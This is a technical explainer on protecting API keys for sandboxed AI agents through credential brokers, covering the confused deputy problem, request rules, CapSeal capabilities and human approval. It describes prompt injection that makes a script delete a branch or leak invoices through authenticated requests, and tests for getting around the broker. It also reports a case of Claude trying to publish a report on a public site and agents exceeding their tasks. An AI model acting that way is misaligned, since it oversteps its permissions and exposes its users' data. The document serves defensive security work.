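1. **Look for the key.** Print the variable that should contain the placeholder, then search the environment and every readable file for eight characters from the middle of the real key. Searching for a fragment avoids bringing the whole key into the sandbox. Repeat the search after logging in to anything.
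2. **Call the real service.** This shows that the broker is adding the key at all. In Daytona's example with GitHub, status code 200 means that the real token arrived, and 401 means that GitHub received the placeholder.
3. **Try the wrong destination.** Send the placeholder to the unapproved server, first directly and then through a redirect from the approved one. The real key should never appear in the unapproved server's log.
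4. **Move the placeholder.** Send it to the approved server in the query, the path, the body and an unusual header. The server's log will show where the broker replaces it.
5. **Return the key.** Have the approved server send back the whole key, then the two halves separately. A broker that scrubs responses should hide the whole key, but the halves will probably get through.
6. **Go around the broker.** Turn off the sandbox's proxy settings and try direct connections, cloud metadata addresses and DNS lookups for a domain the team controls. Kenney and colleagues caution that a timeout shows only that an address was unreachable during that run.

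These tests would have missed CVE-2026-136998. The broker sent the key only to hosts the kit named, so a test server the kit did not name would have received nothing. To find the flaw, Kennedy had to change the kit after approving it. An operator who uses third-party kits can do the same with a disposable key, or compare the hosts in each new version with those in the saved approval.

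## Misuse of a key without theft

Someone who steals a key has a copy they can use from anywhere. It is also possible to misuse a key without getting a copy, by causing a program that has the key to use it. A broker protects the repository key against theft, but if it adds the key to every request for the repository host, it adds it to harmful requests too.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

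In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the operators had given it permission to write there.

Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

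The customer used the compiler's permission without obtaining it. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the customer and the operators, and no way to specify which one to use for each file.

Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer without access to the billing records would have no capability for those records to pass to the compiler.

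### A broker as the deputy

A broker is in much the same position as the compiler. The script chooses a web address, as the customer chose a file name, and the broker supplies the permission. Someone who fills in an invoice description has no access to the finance team's repository, but a prompt injection there can make the script send a request that the broker will authenticate.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which untrusted text gains the authority of the person who set the task. On this view the model is also a deputy, because it takes its task from Dana but reads text written by strangers, and it can mistake that text for Dana's instructions.

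Suppose the broker adds the repository key to any request for `api.github.com`. The script could send all three of these:

```text
PUT    /repos/finance/reports/contents/summaries/2026-12-07.md
DELETE /repos/finance/reports/git/refs/heads/budget-2027
POST   /gists
```

The first request posts the summary. The second deletes a branch, a separate line of work in the repository. The third creates a gist, GitHub's name for a shared snippet of text, which the script could make public and fill with invoices. The broker authenticates all three requests without giving the script the key.

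Narrowing the key's permissions would block only one of the two harmful requests. Creating a gist needs a separate permission, which a narrow key would not have. But GitHub uses the same permission for writing files and deleting branches, so a key that can write files can also delete branches.

An agent can misuse access without any attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check blocked the attempt. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within the allowed workspace but did more than they were asked to do.

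### What the broker still gains

With a broker, an attacker can use the key only while the sandbox is running, and only by influencing the code inside it. According to Maiti, someone who compromises the agent gets the proxy's interface, not the raw credentials. They cannot copy the key to their own machine and spend a month exploring the repository with it.

The damage can still outlast the run. The deleted branch can't be restored unless someone has a copy, and a public gist stays up until someone removes it. If the key has enough permissions, the script could also use the broker to authenticate a request that creates a new credential. If the hostile invoice description stays in the billing system, next Monday's script may do the same thing.

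All authenticated requests pass through one place, where the team can log them. The log makes it much easier to find out afterwards which branches the script deleted. It is less useful for noticing that something is wrong because, as Anthropic points out, a successful attack appears in the log only as an authorised API call.

Four of the risk scores that Kenney and colleagues gave, each out of 25, show the difference between theft and misuse:

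| Threat | Before the vault | After the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of credentials at runtime | 20 | 4 |
| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |

The scores are expert judgements and are useful only for ranking, so a score of 4 does not mean a fifth of the risk of a score of 20. The vault is most effective against threats that involve finding or copying a key.

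The score of 12 for prompt injection may be too low for a team whose keys have write access. The vault stops an injected script from taking the repository key, but the script can still delete the branch. Kenney and colleagues say the most valuable next step is to run an established prompt injection benchmark against a vault, which would measure the remaining risk.

### Rules about the request

To prevent misuse, something outside the sandbox has to check what each request does as well as where it goes. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking each request's method (such as GET or DELETE), path, format and volume, and whether the user is allowed to make it.

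The conditions in Vercel's rules, called matchers, can cover the method and path, but according to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, "Matchers alone never block traffic." They only select the requests that a rule applies to. A request that matches no rule still reaches the approved host, just without the key. The script could then put an attacker's own key in it, as in the theft of files from Claude Cowork. To block everything else, the customer has to add a final rule that rejects it:

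```json
{
  "allow": {
    "api.github.com": [
      {
        "match": {
          "method": ["PUT"],
          "path": {
            "startsWith": "/repos/finance/reports/contents/summaries/"
          }
        },
        "transform": [
          { "headers": { "Authorization": "Bearer <repository key>" } }
        ]
      },
      { "response": { "statusCode": 403 } }
    ]
  }
}
```

The broker applies the first rule that matches. It adds the key to the request that posts the summary and rejects the other two with a 403 error, without contacting GitHub. The script can still overwrite older summaries in the same folder.

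NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* describes similar rules in OpenShell, the company's sandbox software. These rules can also specify which program may make the request. OpenShell's built-in read-only setting allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods that normally change nothing. Docker can also match a request's method, path and query.

Rules like these rely on the service using a different method or address for each operation. If the script pushed its summary with Git instead of GitHub's web API, adding a file and deleting a branch would use the same method and address and differ only in the request body, which is in Git's own format. GraphQL, a query language that many APIs support, has the same problem, since programs usually send both reads and changes to a single address. OpenShell can inspect GraphQL requests to identify the operation. By default, it also does not use a stored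 credential on a connection it cannot inspect.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that replaces a placeholder with the real secret only after authorising the particular call. If the agent bypasses the gateway with another tool, that tool has no secret to use.

### CapSeal's narrower grants

Jin and colleagues take this further in CapSeal, which is close to Hardy's idea of a capability. The agent first has to obtain a capability for one kind of request:

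1. The agent's software opens a session. The broker asks the operating system which process has connected, so the process cannot give a false identity.
2. The agent requests a capability, stating which secret it needs and the method, host, path and format of the request.
3. A policy grants the capability, refuses it, or requires further approval.
4. The broker returns a handle, which works only in that session, for a limited time and number of calls.
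5. The agent sends the handle with the contents of the request. It also includes a sequence number, a value that it has not used before and the time, so that nobody can capture the message and send it again.
6. The broker checks the session, the limits, the destination, the headers and the size of the request, and then checks the body against a schema, which defines the fields it may contain.
7. If every check passes, the broker adds the key, sends the request and removes credentials from the response.

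The broker records each decision in an audit trail whose entries are cryptographically linked, so that later changes to the record are detectable. For the summary, the main part of the capability might be:

```json
{
  "secret_id": "REPOSITORY_KEY",
  "method": ["PUT"],
  "host": "api.github.com",
  "path_template": "/repos/finance/reports/contents/summaries/2026-12-07.md",
  "body_schema_ref": "jtd:SummaryFile.v1"
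}
```

With this capability, the script can write one file but cannot delete a branch, create a gist or overwrite last week's summary. For SSH, the broker runs an approved command itself instead of forwarding an SSH agent that would sign any login.

Much depends on the policy, because the agent itself asks for capabilities. If the policy grants any path on `api.github.com`, an agent under an attacker's influence can ask for permission to delete the branch.

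The schema also checks the form of the request more than its meaning. CapSeal uses JSON Type Definition, which can limit a field to a fixed list of values but cannot restrict the content of free text. GitHub takes the contents of a file as a single Base64 string, so a file listing every invoice would match the schema just as a proper summary would. CapSeal's separate size limit would help, since a summary is much shorter than a year of invoices.

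### What the CapSeal tests found

Jin and colleagues describe only an evaluation plan in their abstract, but they have carried out part of it. Using fixed prompts and real connections to local servers, they compared CapSeal with two baselines that gave the agent direct access to the secret.

| Test | Two baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| API key appeared in output the agent could see | 100% of trials | 0% |
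| SSH secret appeared in output the agent could see | 0% | 0% |
| Unauthorised use of a credential succeeded | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary task succeeded | 100% | 100% |

The first row is good evidence that CapSeal keeps an API key hidden, at least against these prompts. The third row gives no evidence that CapSeal prevents misuse, because the attempts also failed on the baselines, without CapSeal. The margins of error suggest about 100 trials of each scenario, so even a true success rate of 3% could have produced no successes.

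The misuse scenarios covered only requests outside the agent's permission, such as a forbidden path or command, and not harmful uses of a permitted request, such as putting all the invoices in the summary. Jin and colleagues also planned an extension on tool poisoning, in which an attacker plants instructions in a tool's description, but report no results for it.

CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 to an SSH command, so speed is no reason to avoid such checks.

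*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) has a more informative test of misuse. Its confused deputy attack succeeded on an ordinary agent system and failed when a broker of about 160 lines of code enforced the agent's limits. The broker also stopped token theft, an attempt to gain extra permissions and an attack by a compromised helper agent. The test covers only four attacks, chosen by the broker's designers, but it does show that the broker made a difference. A hijacked agent could still do anything its narrowed token allowed.

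### Separate identities for reading and writing

Another way to limit misuse is to give the agent no write access. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes this approach in Agentic Workflows, the company's system for running agents in automated repository tasks. The agent has read-only permissions by default. To change something, it produces a structured request, such as to add a comment or open a pull request. After the agent finishes, a separate job with write permission carries out the request.

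The finance team could set up its Monday task the same way. The generated script would use one key to read the invoices and return the summary as data. A separate, reviewed program would then use the repository key to post it. The script could not delete a branch, because the program that can write to the repository accepts only summaries.

Separating the jobs does not guarantee that a person checks the output. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that, depending on the settings, the second job may publish content or even merge pull requests automatically. The second job can limit how many times it performs each operation, but that limit would not stop it from publishing a single summary full of confidential invoices.

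### Volume limits and permitted steps

dvergr's documentation calls the remaining risk "use-not-read": an agent that cannot read a key can still run up charges, abuse permission to write, or send data out through an allowed request. It lists quotas per minute and per day among the planned improvements.

A volume limit suits the invoice task because the team knows roughly how much data the task needs. If the billing API returns up to 100 invoices per request and a normal week has about 60, the broker could allow two requests per run. A hostile script could then take at most 200 invoices instead of the company's whole history. The harness could also write a rule for each run that allows only last week's dates in the query, so the script couldn't read older invoices.

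Limits on individual requests do not prevent harmful combinations of permitted requests. The script is allowed to read invoices and post files to the repository, but the team does not want it to post the invoices there. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found that limiting the combined effect of an agent's actions was one of the main unsolved problems.

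### Approving the exact action

A person can sometimes tell that an action is wrong when a fixed rule would miss it. OpenPort, a gateway between agents and applications proposed by Zhu and colleagues, treats every change as a draft by default and applies it only after someone approves it. An operator can let chosen actions run without review, preferably for a limited time.

The approval has to apply to the action that the gateway later carries out. OpenPort can ensure this with a preflight check, which calculates the likely effect of a request and returns a fingerprint:

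```text
fingerprint = H(C(tool, contents, effect))
```

Here `C` puts the three items into a standard form, and the hash function `H` turns the result into a short code that changes if any item changes. Suppose Dana approves deleting a branch called `old-draft`. If the agent then asks to delete `budget-2027`, the fingerprint does not match and the gateway refuses the request.

The situation may also change between approval and action. A colleague might add work to `old-draft` an hour after Dana approves its deletion. An optional part of OpenPort records the state of the branch during the preflight check, before anyone approves the request. It checks the state again just before deletion and blocks the deletion if the state has changed.

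Users learn more from a prompt to approve a specific request than from a prompt to approve the program that will make it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. A prompt from a broker could instead show the script's request to delete a particular branch.

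### The cost of detailed rules

Rules precise enough to stop misuse take work to write and maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. In NVIDIA's instructions, the operator starts the sandbox, watches the log for refused requests, edits the policy, loads it and checks it, then repeats this as needed.

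Hardy's colleagues had the same experience with file permissions. Each clause they added to allow something new made some previously secure program insecure, and each restriction broke a legitimate program. When Hardy last counted, the conditions for opening a file included fourteen "ands" and "ors".

The objection is strongest for open-ended work, because nobody can list in advance every request a coding agent will need to fix an unfamiliar fault. But the invoice task makes the same few requests every Monday, and the team could write rules for them in an afternoon. The team would have to update the rules when an API changed, but a forgotten update would normally stop the summary rather than expose the invoices.

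### Approval by habit

The main objection to human approval is that people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic put the approval rate in Claude Code at roughly 93% in May 2026 and at 97% in August.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, since most requests are probably harmless. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users would.

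Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and the company has since made it the default for many customers. It would be useful alongside a broker's rules. But a classifier can make mistakes that a fixed rule can't, and in a separate test this one missed 7% of attacks designed to fool it.

Letting people write their own rules in advance does not necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Some approved each action, some relied on a model's review, and some set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. Those who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than those who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than those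 who relied on a model's review.

The rules did little because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent the decisions back to them. Of the 148 harmful actions that went ahead, people had approved 133. Having people approve each action did at least as well as automatic review, unlike in Anthropic's experiment. But Yan's participants saw only 18 short, plain descriptions, while a developer may see hundreds of commands in a day.

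People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap must come from users who just want a different plan, but it still suggests that tools should ask less often and about things that matter. If the finance team's broker approved routine requests automatically and prompted Dana only for deletions and publication, she would see no prompt on most Mondays. A request to delete a branch would then be unusual enough to make her stop and read it.
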